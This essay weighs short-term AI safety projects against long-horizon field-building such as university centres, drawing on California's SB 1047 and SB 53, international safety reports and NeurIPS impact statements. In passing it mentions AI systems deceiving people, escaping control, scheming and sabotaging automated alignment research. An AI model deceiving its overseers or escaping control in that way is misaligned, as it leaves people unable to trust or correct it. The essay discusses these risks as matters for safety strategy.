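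| Weight on early results | Weight on results after 2032 | Six-year programme | One-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.29 (Taylor) | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.54 (MacAskill) | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The programme and the project are practically tied with Taylor's ratio, and the programme is clearly ahead with MacAskill's. But if most of the late probability were around 2045, the project would come out ahead, because neither Taylor nor MacAskill values a future where AI arrives in 2045 more highly than one where it arrives in 2027.

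Leverage matters this much only because the two options were already close. Under the forecast with an 80% chance of early arrival and a 10% chance of arrival after 2032, the project scores 5.1 with the early multiplier, while the programme scores only about 1.5 even with MacAskill's ratio.

### If most safety work already targets early arrival

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists considerations on both sides. Four of them favour acting on shorter timelines:

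- Fewer people will have had the chance to work on safety.
- The world will be easier to predict.
- If catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the danger lies in unusually early arrivals.
- It is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round.

Five favour longer timelines:

- Many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later.
- Some work needs many steps in sequence or years of compounding growth.
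- A later American administration may be more open to regulation.
- If catastrophe is very likely overall, the worlds with a real chance of survival may be the ones where AI comes late.
- The best futures may need more time to prepare for, although China's growing influence counts against this.

Delaney finds the reasons to focus on shorter timelines a bit stronger and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile of a person's forecast, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. Delaney also expects people to specialise, with staff at AI companies focusing on very early dates and high-school students on later ones.

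How well the list holds up depends partly on what other people are working on. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, Ord wrote in January 2026 that work on early arrival was "less of a hedge and more of a full-on bet", but he was less certain by March. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the community's effort goes towards each timeline, which would help settle the question.

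Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for evidence of how people divide their effort between early and late arrival. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The median respondent gave even odds of AGI, defined as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, by 2033, and only 22% put even odds at 2030 or earlier. If effort followed these beliefs, much of it would go to preparing for AGI in the 2030s. But people can work on early arrival without thinking it likely, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views.

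If Ord's January description was right, the argument from neglect loses much of its force, because Cotton-Barratt's point about diminishing returns also applies to a crowd of people preparing for 2028. Some of the argument survives, since most of those people could switch to preparing for 2035 if transformative AI didn't arrive in 2028, while nobody can go back and help in 2028. But they could only take up work that could wait until they switched. Delaney makes an exception for community building, which nobody can rush at the end, and this also limits the argument about switching. Work that takes many years of sequential steps becomes more attractive if few people have started it.

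The argument from predictability still holds, because the next two years are easier to foresee than the next ten, however many people are planning for them. The considerations about junior staff and a later administration don't depend on crowding either, though a senior official has little to gain from the extra years.

The two arguments about the likelihood of catastrophe depend on a person's estimate of the risk. Effort tends to change the outcome most when success and failure are both realistic possibilities. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% may think that only the early scenarios are in real doubt, while someone who puts it at 80% may think the early scenarios are nearly hopeless but the late ones could still go well with effort. The surveyed leaders' estimates of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, so the field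 as a whole cannot rely on either argument.

If work on early arrival is already crowded, predictability is the only one of the four short-timeline considerations that still applies fully to everyone, and Delaney's case for favouring early dates is hard to justify for an additional person or dollar. If it isn't crowded, favouring early dates is reasonable, but a single target date is still a poor way to judge a long-horizon programme. Under the forecast with a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, the 30th percentile falls before 2030, so a plan built around it leaves out the late arrivals that give the six-year programme all its value. Delaney acknowledges this problem, noting that in theory people should consider the effects of their actions across all timelines, weighted by likelihood.

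## Why some of the work cannot be started later

The strongest objection to hedging builds on Delaney's point that people can switch from short-term plans to long-term ones more easily than the reverse. On this view, everyone who can help with an early arrival of transformative AI should do so now. If it hasn't arrived by 2029, they can found the university centres then.

Waiting has option value, the benefit of leaving a choice open until more information comes in. A team that starts a six-year programme in January 2027 commits itself before it knows whether transformative AI will arrive late, while a team that waits until January 2029 spends nothing on the programme if it arrives in 2027 or 2028.

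In the running example, with a 30% chance of arrival after 2032, the six-year programme scores 3.0 and the one-year project 2.7. A team could also do the project first and start the programme in January 2029, finishing at the end of 2034. Suppose 6 of the 30 percentage points fall in 2033 and 2034. The delayed programme then scores 0.24 × 10 = 2.4, which brings the total with the project to 5.1. A team that starts the programme now scores 3.0, plus at most 0.6 from short projects in 2033 and 2034, for a total of at most 3.6. Doing the project first therefore scores higher, unless the wait cuts the programme's value from 10 to less than 4.

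The plan also assumes that the team will know when to switch. Ord warns in *Broad Timelines* that the uncertainty probably won't clear up until transformative AI is almost here. A team that in 2029 still expects AI in two years would carry on with short projects, and might do the same in 2031, so it should choose a switching date in advance. Starting early also leaves some flexibility. Alex Lawsen, a careers adviser, pointed out in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one, though that only helps a student who gets some warning.

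### Ten people for ten years

Todd, commenting on Lawsen's post in 2023, argued that 100 people working for one year won't achieve nearly as much as 10 people working for ten years, though both total 100 person-years. The small team can run a study, discover that its main concept is confused, replace it and try again, perhaps ten times. The large team can run many more studies, but they all start from the same confused concept. Adding people doesn't shorten this kind of serial work much, because its steps have to follow one another.

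In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a simplified model in which solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes the whole parallel part, because 24 years is too short to finish the 25-year pieces.

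Soares invented these numbers to argue against speeding up AI, and they are of little use to field-builders now. If AI arrives in eight years, a 25-year piece of work won't be finished whether it starts today or in 2029. Setting aside the chance that AI systems could complete unfinished work, a two-year wait matters only for tasks that take between six and eight years. One commenter objected that Soares's examples were all mathematical or theoretical, while engineering is much easier to divide among many people. Another replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. AI has since improved most at mathematics, so theoretical work may now take far less than 25 years.

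Some field-building is limited mainly by labour. A course can take twice as many students if it hires twice as many teachers. Other tasks take a certain amount of time however many people work on them:

- **Forming a generation of supervisors.** Students have to finish their own training and do some independent research before they can train others well.
- **Earning trust.** A ministry learns whose advice is reliable by seeing how that advice turns out.
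- **Changing minds.** People need time to meet an argument repeatedly, raise objections and see evidence build up.
- **Testing an institution.** Nobody knows whether an incident-reporting body works until it has handled some incidents, or whether a journal can outlast its founding editor until that editor leaves.

### Building early and researching late

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) argued that different kinds of work suit different times. Research on a specific danger tends to be worth more when done later, because people are "nearsighted" about the future. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that another part of the problem mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value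 it would have if done later.

Work that changes a movement's direction is worth more when done early, because fewer people then spend years going the wrong way. The same goes for education, which a person can use for the rest of a career, and for recruitment, because recruits can bring in others. Ord suggested that an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though he warned that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Money, influence and committed people also keep their value when plans change, because a movement can redirect them to whichever problem turns out to matter.

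Ord also gave serial depth as a reason to start early, but he was least certain about this factor. The business examples he knew of suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord's argument supports field-building much less strongly now than it did in 2014, when he relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows 20% a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 4.3 times as large in eight years and 1.4 times in two. The dangers are also closer and easier to see. Anyone who expects human-level AI in 2028 is already in the period when Ord recommended direct work.

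### Leaving safety work to the end

The newest version of the switch-later plan relies on AI to do the work. *Which questions can't we punt?*, by researchers at Forethought, advises people working on AI strategy to concentrate on decisions that can't wait until their research capacity is 100 times greater, which the researchers guess is about five years away. Most other questions will take far less work to answer then.

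A commenter on the essay calculated that a 50% chance of AI doing the work in time removes about half the value of doing it now, and a 90% chance removes about nine-tenths. The commenter thought few questions deserved more than 90%, while one of the essay's writers thought such confidence was often reasonable. Another commenter pointed out that strategy is almost pure thinking, whereas building a coalition takes time that extra thinking can't replace. The essay makes exceptions for coalitions, hard-to-reverse choices and questions that need a lot of serial time. Forethought similarly says elsewhere that not all long-timeline work can be "costlessly deferred".

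In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes responds to an older form of this plan. By "endgame" he means the period just before, or even after, people start working with AI powerful enough to escape control. He agrees that some safety work has to wait until then, when researchers will know more and have prototypes to test. He gives several reasons not to postpone the rest, and fast AI research assistants weaken some of those reasons much more than others.

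Money can't quickly buy a larger research team, because good researchers are scarce and new ones need training. AI weakens this reason for starting early more than the others. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new AI researchers can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs.

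**Research time.** Byrnes expects conceptual research to take years, and supporting tools also take time to build and test. AI should shorten both, but only up to a point. Trammell argues that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes a model in which researchers do the most easily divided tasks first. In that model, multiplying research effort by ten million speeds up technological progress only about 13 times. Even so, if the same speed-up applied to alignment, 25 years of research would take about two.

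**Finding a fix.** Researchers may see an AI system deceive people and not know how to stop it, or they may try a fix that hides the problem while making it worse. AI has weakened this premise for failures that researchers can measure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods that reduced common alignment failures, including deception. The best one outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. However, Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people can judge experimental work fairly well but have more trouble with conceptual work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the AI agents aren't trying to sabotage it.

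Counterintuitive ideas can take years to win broad agreement. Byrnes cites evolution and plate tectonics as cases where acceptance seems to have required a new generation. AI can help produce clearer arguments and better evidence, but it won't speed up generational turnover, so the premise that persuasion takes years mostly holds.

A careful developer close to building transformative AI can't take its time if a less careful one is about to deploy. AI assistants don't remove that pressure, because competitors will have them too. Byrnes expects that delaying AI will become harder once many powerful actors think they can win the race.

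Safety findings can influence which kind of AI people build, but a safer approach will struggle to catch up once another is nearly finished. Companies have already invested heavily in large language models, so a finding in 2027 is more likely to change details of those models than to move companies to a different approach.

Byrnes adds that the endgame may already have begun. He doubted this when he wrote, but the November 2026 forecasts make it much more plausible. That is a reason to work now on the scenario where transformative AI arrives soon, but it doesn't strengthen the argument for a new university centre.

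### If nothing can work in time

One argument for long-horizon work is supposed to apply however soon someone expects transformative AI. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* asks what a researcher should do if catastrophe is likely soon and no available approach can make it less likely. That assumption makes short-term work useless, so recruiting researchers and building a field is the better choice, even if transformative AI will probably arrive first. The post's author does not hold this view.

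The argument holds in the running example, where transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2032. The project originally scored 3.5 and the programme 1.0. If the project achieves nothing in the early case, its score falls to 0.3, below the programme's.

But the conclusion holds regardless of timelines only if early work is worth exactly nothing. Suppose arrival after 2032 has a 1% chance, so that the programme scores 0.1, and early arrival has a 97% chance. A project worth 0.2 if AI arrives early then scores about 0.19 from that case alone. For someone with very short timelines, a small chance of helping soon is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion.

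Confidence that nothing can help is also hard to justify. One commenter on the post objected that people have hardly tried any near-term approaches, let alone seen many fail. Anthropic's result is modest evidence that some technical work can help quickly. Anyone who assumes nothing can help must also rule out slowing AI down, which someone pessimistic about technical fixes might consider the most promising near-term option. The long-term programme also needs a realistic way to succeed if AI comes late.

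### When a two-year wait costs more than two years

We can estimate how much waiting would delay a particular programme by comparing a start in January 2027 with one in January 2029 that has as much money and as many staff as the programme can use. The delay is two years if the later start progresses at the same pace, less if it progresses faster, and more if it progresses more slowly or never reaches the same point. The table gives rough judgements for several kinds of field-building.

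| Field-building | Cost of waiting two years | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short courses, fellowships and career grants | Less than two years | Extra money and staff can make up much of the time |
| A textbook or an ordinary doctoral programme | About two years | Each stage takes roughly as long whenever it starts |
| A network whose trainees train others | About two years, but with fewer people on any given date | Growth compounds |
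| A centre that depends on a particular founder or a few senior supervisors | More than two years | They may commit to something else |
| Reporting practices in an area without settled habits | More than two years | Reformers may have to undo other habits first |
| A coalition to regulate or slow AI | More than two years | Opposition may harden as powerful AI gets closer |

Starting a programme two years late can greatly reduce its value, because it loses the last two years of work before transformative AI arrives. If AI arrives at the end of 2034, a programme that takes six years to become useful gets two useful years if it starts in 2027 and none if it starts in 2029. A network that grows 40% a year, which was Todd's 2023 estimate of the AI safety community's growth rate, will be about half as large on any given date if it starts two years late.

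In the running example, switching later is still the better plan even if the delayed programme is worth half as much. The programme would then score 1.2 instead of 2.4, bringing the total with the project to 3.9, compared with the 3.6 that an immediate start could reach. But if early work is also so crowded that one more project is worth only half as much, the total falls to about 2.6 and starting the programme now is better. Someone with a strong short project and an offer from an ordinary doctoral programme should therefore usually do the project first, provided the offer will still be there afterwards.

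## Academic credibility and its influence on policy

Although trust takes years to earn, a new university centre might influence policy fairly early if its professors advise officials. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Academic work on AI safety gives researchers standing, so that people outside their field take them seriously.
2. Officials rely on people with standing.
3. Those people's advice changes policy.
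4. The change comes before transformative AI does.

The argument also assumes that the advice will favour safety, but in 2024 several eminent scientists advised against a safety measure.

### Professors on both sides of SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, hire an independent auditor and keep the ability to shut a model down completely.

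On 7 August 2024, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders in support of SB 1047. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) said that the bill contained the "bare minimum for effective regulation".

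The day before, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, often called the godmother of AI, had argued against the bill in Fortune magazine. CalChamber (2024), which represents California businesses, repeated her warning that it would stifle innovation. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with Li, according to Fortune (2024). Bengio replied in the same magazine with *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), in which he expressed great respect for Li's science but disagreed with her about the bill. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto collected 228 signatures, the first two from Berkeley professors Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez. VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also opposed the bill.

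Academic standing got people on both sides a hearing, so a legislator could have cited a famous AI scientist for either vote.

House Science Committee Democrats made an objection that had little to do with anyone's fame. They wrote to the speaker of California's Assembly that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem, that the standards and tests the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped, and that safety researchers disagreed among themselves. More research could answer an objection like that, whoever did it. In 2024, supporters of the bill had famous advocates but not an agreed set of methods, and academic work on AI safety could help to supply the methods. (The lawmakers may of course have had other reasons for opposing the bill.)

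Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but asked for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading. That day he also named several experts to help the state develop such rules. One was Li, who had opposed the bill, as ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* pointed out.

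Silicon Valley lobbyists had made the bill their top target, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. That pressure might have led the governor to veto it even without Li's influence, though the split among scientists made a veto easier to defend.

### A new law one year later

Li led Newsom's working group with two others. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was dean of computing at Berkeley. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the governor's office introduced them as leading experts. None of them was known mainly for AI safety research. SB 1047 had passed the legislature with broad support, and Tech Policy Press writes that Newsom convened the group to move negotiations forward.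 For that purpose, people both sides would listen to were probably more useful than alignment specialists.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. Gonzalez, the second person to sign the letter asking for a veto, was one of its 23 authors. Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish certain employees who warn of serious dangers.

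There is good evidence that California's officials deferred to the group. An early version of SB 53, which was only a statement of intent, already referred to the group's findings, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, two months before the group published a draft of its report. The final law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits the group with "sound principles for policy" and cites its report as evidence that AI's growing abilities could pose catastrophic risks.

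It is harder to tell whether the advice changed the law. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office says the law builds on the group's recommendations. Wiener's office says in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill enacts them. Both offices had an interest in presenting the law as the experts' choice.

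The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* for legislators before a hearing. The analysis says SB 53 took some of the group's recommendations but also drew on SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act. SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, so the group can't take credit for those ideas.

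New York, which did not have Newsom's group to advise it, offers a rough comparison. By September 2025 its legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which also required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, and set much higher fines than California's, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. California might well have ended up with something similar without the group. The group is more likely to have influenced two provisions that it recommended and the New York bill lacked: a transparency report for each model that a company releases, and an internal channel for reporting problems.

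The group had less success when its advice met resistance from industry. It had emphasised independent evaluation of developers' safety protocols, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The committee reports that legislators removed the audits to satisfy opponents. In the same round of changes, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. When Newsom signed the law, the group's three leaders praised it as a step towards their principle of "trust but verify". Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, points out in its critique *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcers would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

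So academic advice probably helped get a modest law passed and gave it some of its details, but couldn't save the provision that would have cost companies the most. Other academics have also found it easier to agree on modest measures. *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a press report on Senator Jerry McNerney's website, says that many AI scholars backed his 2025 bill for voluntary testing, and that such narrower proposals were winning over opponents of SB 1047.

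### The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Governments agreed on an international scientific assessment of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition came out about 14 months later, in January 2025, and the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February 2026. Bengio chaired both editions, and his reputation comes mainly from his work on deep learning.

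More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised Bengio on the second edition. Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). China, India and the European Union also nominated members. The United States is not on the published list and declined to endorse the edition, which is a serious gap because most leading AI companies are American.

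The writers had full control of the content but made no policy recommendations. They also narrowed the second edition to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Such a report can inform a decision without arguing for a particular one. Bengio seems comfortable with this. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he leaves the next steps to policymakers and says he does not expect the following summit, in Delhi, to produce treaties.

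California's legislators used the first edition. The committee's analysis of SB 53 adopts the report's division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It also uses the report's "evidence dilemma", which is that measures based on weak evidence may not work, but waiting for strong evidence may leave governments too late to act. The analysis came only eight months after the report was published. Officials clearly relied on a scientific assessment here, but this doesn't show that the report changed any legislator's vote.

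The United Nations has begun more slowly. In a 2024 report, an advisory board set up by UN secretary-general António Guterres recommended an international scientific panel on AI. Common Dreams reports that around the time of the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres described the panel as the starting point for a system the UN was still building. The panel was calling for shared standards and ways to monitor AI. It is too early to credit the panel with any change in policy, and someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 has little reason to wait for such a change.

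These cases suggest that governments look for people with standing when they want expert advice. They are much weaker evidence that the advice changes what governments do, and we can learn little from them about how strongly officials respond to expert evidence in general. To measure that, researchers would have to compare officials who received academic advice with similar officials who did not. New York is the closest case here to such a comparison.

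### The institutions that AI safety built outside universities

The people who write these reports need not be academics. Of the 24 people in the 2026 edition's main writing group, 13 came from outside universities, including staff from Forethought, Epoch AI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception. Of the 24 senior advisers, however, 17 were at universities.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field came to have so many institutions of its own. For years most academics regarded alignment as a fringe subject, according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of models, compares academics' suspicion to how people feel about religious recruiters. Meanwhile, training advanced models became far too expensive for universities. Safety researchers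 moved to companies and nonprofits, trained newcomers in programmes such as MATS, and published on preprint servers or on LessWrong, a web forum popular with people worried about AI.

The main gain was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, offered detailed, friendly discussion within days. People who already know one another can also share results and hire without much vetting. Nonprofits gave researchers some of the freedom of a university, and no company publicity department decided what they could publish.

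AI safety research lacked outside scrutiny. Many researchers, funders and company employees in the field live in the same few cities, work in the same offices and are friends or partners, so an idea can become popular without having to convince outsiders. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Another group of researchers compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. The group took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

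Transformer argues that the field also gave up the "inherited legitimacy of academia", citing a survey in which most American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest. The argument is plausible, but the survey doesn't show whether people who trust scientists also trust a nonprofit's researchers. The international report suggests that nonprofit staff can reach governments if they work under a well-known chair. Transformer is also part of the circle it criticises, since the article discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving.

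A harsher critic from outside the field thinks safety advocates have hardly tried to earn scientific credibility. *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* argues that they developed their main beliefs in blogs and informal conversations, then took them straight to the public and legislators. It says they bypassed academic science partly because they thought it was too slow and partly because they held it in contempt. The critic would start by spending a few million dollars on peer-reviewed research into whether AGI is dangerous at all. Credentialed researchers would run the projects without having to share the field's assumptions, and funding would grow if evidence of danger did.

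The historical claim is too strong. Russell founded a centre for this kind of research at Berkeley about a decade ago, and funders have since supported doctoral students, professors and academic institutes. The funding plan also assumes that AGI is decades away and that money spent later, when people know more, would therefore achieve far more than money spent today. The forecasts of November 2026 make that a poor assumption. But the complaint about scrutiny doesn't depend on timelines. People who find the evidence for catastrophic risk weak are unlikely to be persuaded by hearing it from more people in the same community. The House Democrats' letter also shows that disagreement among researchers can be used as an argument against a bill.

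### The case against relying on universities

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that universities are bureaucratic and slow but says the world relies on them to tell "knowledge from quackery". Its author wants AI safety to become a respected academic field, and thinks that having to publish also forces researchers to turn vague worries into problems they can solve.

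Several commenters thought this got the incentives backwards. A researcher who needs publications will choose a problem that yields a paper within a year, and such problems may not include the core of alignment. One commenter guessed that academia might solve the problem in 100 years when the world needed an answer in ten. The author replied that breakthroughs come from working on problems in detail, and that even a distorted measure of progress would be better than none.

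Another commenter warned that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would probably take the money, let its professors carry on with their existing work and mention AGI safety in the press release. The commenter thought donors would do better to fund a specific project by a specific professor, because they could judge it on its merits. This matters to donors who hope to buy credibility, because an endowed chair can give its holder standing with officials even if the holder's research has little to do with catastrophic risk. The holder's advice might then have little to do with it either.

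*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who started a doctorate in Germany and left, argues that ability matters much more than degrees in machine learning. When it was written, the people leading interpretability work at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degrees. A doctorate takes three to seven years, most papers have no effect outside academia, and students often work on less urgent problems because they can't see what is happening inside the companies. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* still accepts that a doctorate adds credibility in governance and is essential for becoming a professor.

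A degree may matter little for joining an alignment team but quite a lot for advising a parliament. Technical researchers can show their skill to an AI company by building something that works, but a minister usually can't judge the code and has to rely on signals such as a professorship or a prize.

### Using standing and building it

Bengio, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes all had distinguished careers before any government asked them for a report on frontier AI. The two reports are therefore evidence for using the standing that experts already have, which can be quick. Newsom's group finished its report in about nine months, and California had a new law three months later. Someone who persuaded an eminent scientist to study AI risk, or paid for a research assistant and a year's leave from teaching, could expect results within two years, but this would not be long-horizon field-building.

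Building new credibility takes much longer. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2034, and governors seldom consult new graduates. That student's reputation will matter mainly if transformative AI comes late. By 2040, for example, many of today's senior advisers will have retired, and governments will need experts who began their careers around now.

New researchers can be useful before they are famous. The California report lists Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer first among its authors and its three eminent leaders last. Bommasani and Singer also helped write the second international report, as did Stephen Casper of MIT, who had already done safety research as a doctoral student. A senior scientist's name can get a report read, but somebody has to know the evidence well enough to write it, and a university centre could train such people in a few years.

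This gives long-horizon field-building some value even if transformative AI arrives early. In the running example, the six-year programme was worth 10 if transformative AI arrived after 2032 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the programme is a university centre that hires well-known professors, and their advice is worth 1 if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029 and 2 if it arrives between 2030 and 2032.

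| Chance of arrival by end of 2029 / 2030 to 2032 / after 2032 | Centre without early advice | Centre with early advice | One-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 / 30% | 3.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 80 / 10 / 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The early advice doubles the centre's score under the second forecast, but the one-year project still scores much higher. For the centre to match the project, its advice would have to be worth almost 3 if AI arrived by the end of 2029, about three-quarters of what the project achieves in that case.

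Even the smaller figure may be too high. The professors might have advised the government from their old universities anyway, so the centre should count only the extra advice that its money makes possible, such as a report that a professor would otherwise have had no time to write or a junior researcher's work on the evidence. A donor could also pay for those things directly, without founding a centre, and get them sooner.

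## Safety norms in mainstream machine learning

A university centre could also influence AI development without going through a government. Its staff would teach, review papers and build tests for others to use, which might change what machine learning researchers expect of one another. Machine learning is the field that produces today's AI systems, and most of its researchers do not work on safety.

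### What a research norm is

A research norm is a practice that researchers follow because their peers expect it, whether or not a written rule requires it. For example, publishing the results of tests for dangerous abilities would be a norm if people who release language models usually did it and colleagues questioned those who didn't. A conference could make this a rule, but authors can satisfy a rule with a perfunctory sentence. The tests themselves are a technique, which can exist for years before anyone feels obliged to use it. The view that the field should test more is an opinion, and many researchers hold it without acting on it.

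Safety norms could matter even if transformative AI arrives early, because mainstream machine learning trains most of the people who will build that AI. A student who learns to check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use may keep doing so at an AI company, even if no law or manager requires it.

Norms can also reach developers outside the leading companies, including the many groups that adapt and release open models, which anyone can download. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, people in this community have spent years building evaluations, benchmarks and documentation tools in public. Specialists might help them, but they use different terms and lists of risks, so good practices spread slowly.

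One weakness of the training argument is that a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 won't build a system that arrives in 2028. The people who will build it are already at work, and most of them formed their habits years ago. With so little time, a new norm would help only if it spread quickly among people who have finished their training.

### How quickly norms can spread

The times in this table are rough judgements, counted from the start of a serious effort.

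| Route | How it changes practice | Time to a visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Researchers compete for better scores on a standard test | 1–2 years |
| Release practices | One developer publishes safety results with a model, and users come to expect them from others | 1–3 years |
| People who join AI companies | They bring their habits and teach their teams | Months for a senior recruit, several years for a new graduate |
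| Conference requirements | Authors must address a question before they can publish | About 2 years for a rule, longer for a habit |
| Courses and textbooks | Students meet safety as an ordinary part of the subject | 2–6 years |
| Supervisors | Students copy the people who train them | 5–10 years |

Conferences provide the best evidence on how quickly safety norms change. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) traces one requirement to 2018, when Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer review should make researchers confront the harm their work might do. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, adopted a version in 2020. Another large conference, ICML (2023), based its paper guidelines on a checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2021.

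A new benchmark can spread faster, though quality isn't the only thing that matters. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 42 people who work on language model safety. Respondents agreed that a benchmark's adoption is associated with who made it, their institution and their country. Most expected at least code that runs and a minimal example. A centre with well-known professors and a competent programmer could therefore have some influence within two years of opening.

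### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible benefits and harms. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers, which averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, with rates of 25% in theory and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and covered subjects such as misuse, fairness and energy use.

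Authors preferred to discuss benefits. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 synonyms for "positive" in the average statement and 3.6 for "negative", a measure they call crude. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements closely and found that some researchers left out harms or mentioned them only briefly. In a separate survey, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had spent less than one.

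This looks mostly like compliance with a rule, but three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the organisers had told them they could decline, and some authors said thinking about the question was the most useful part. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably declined to judge the requirement after one year with little guidance. In 2021, after that single year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked, among many other things, whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society.

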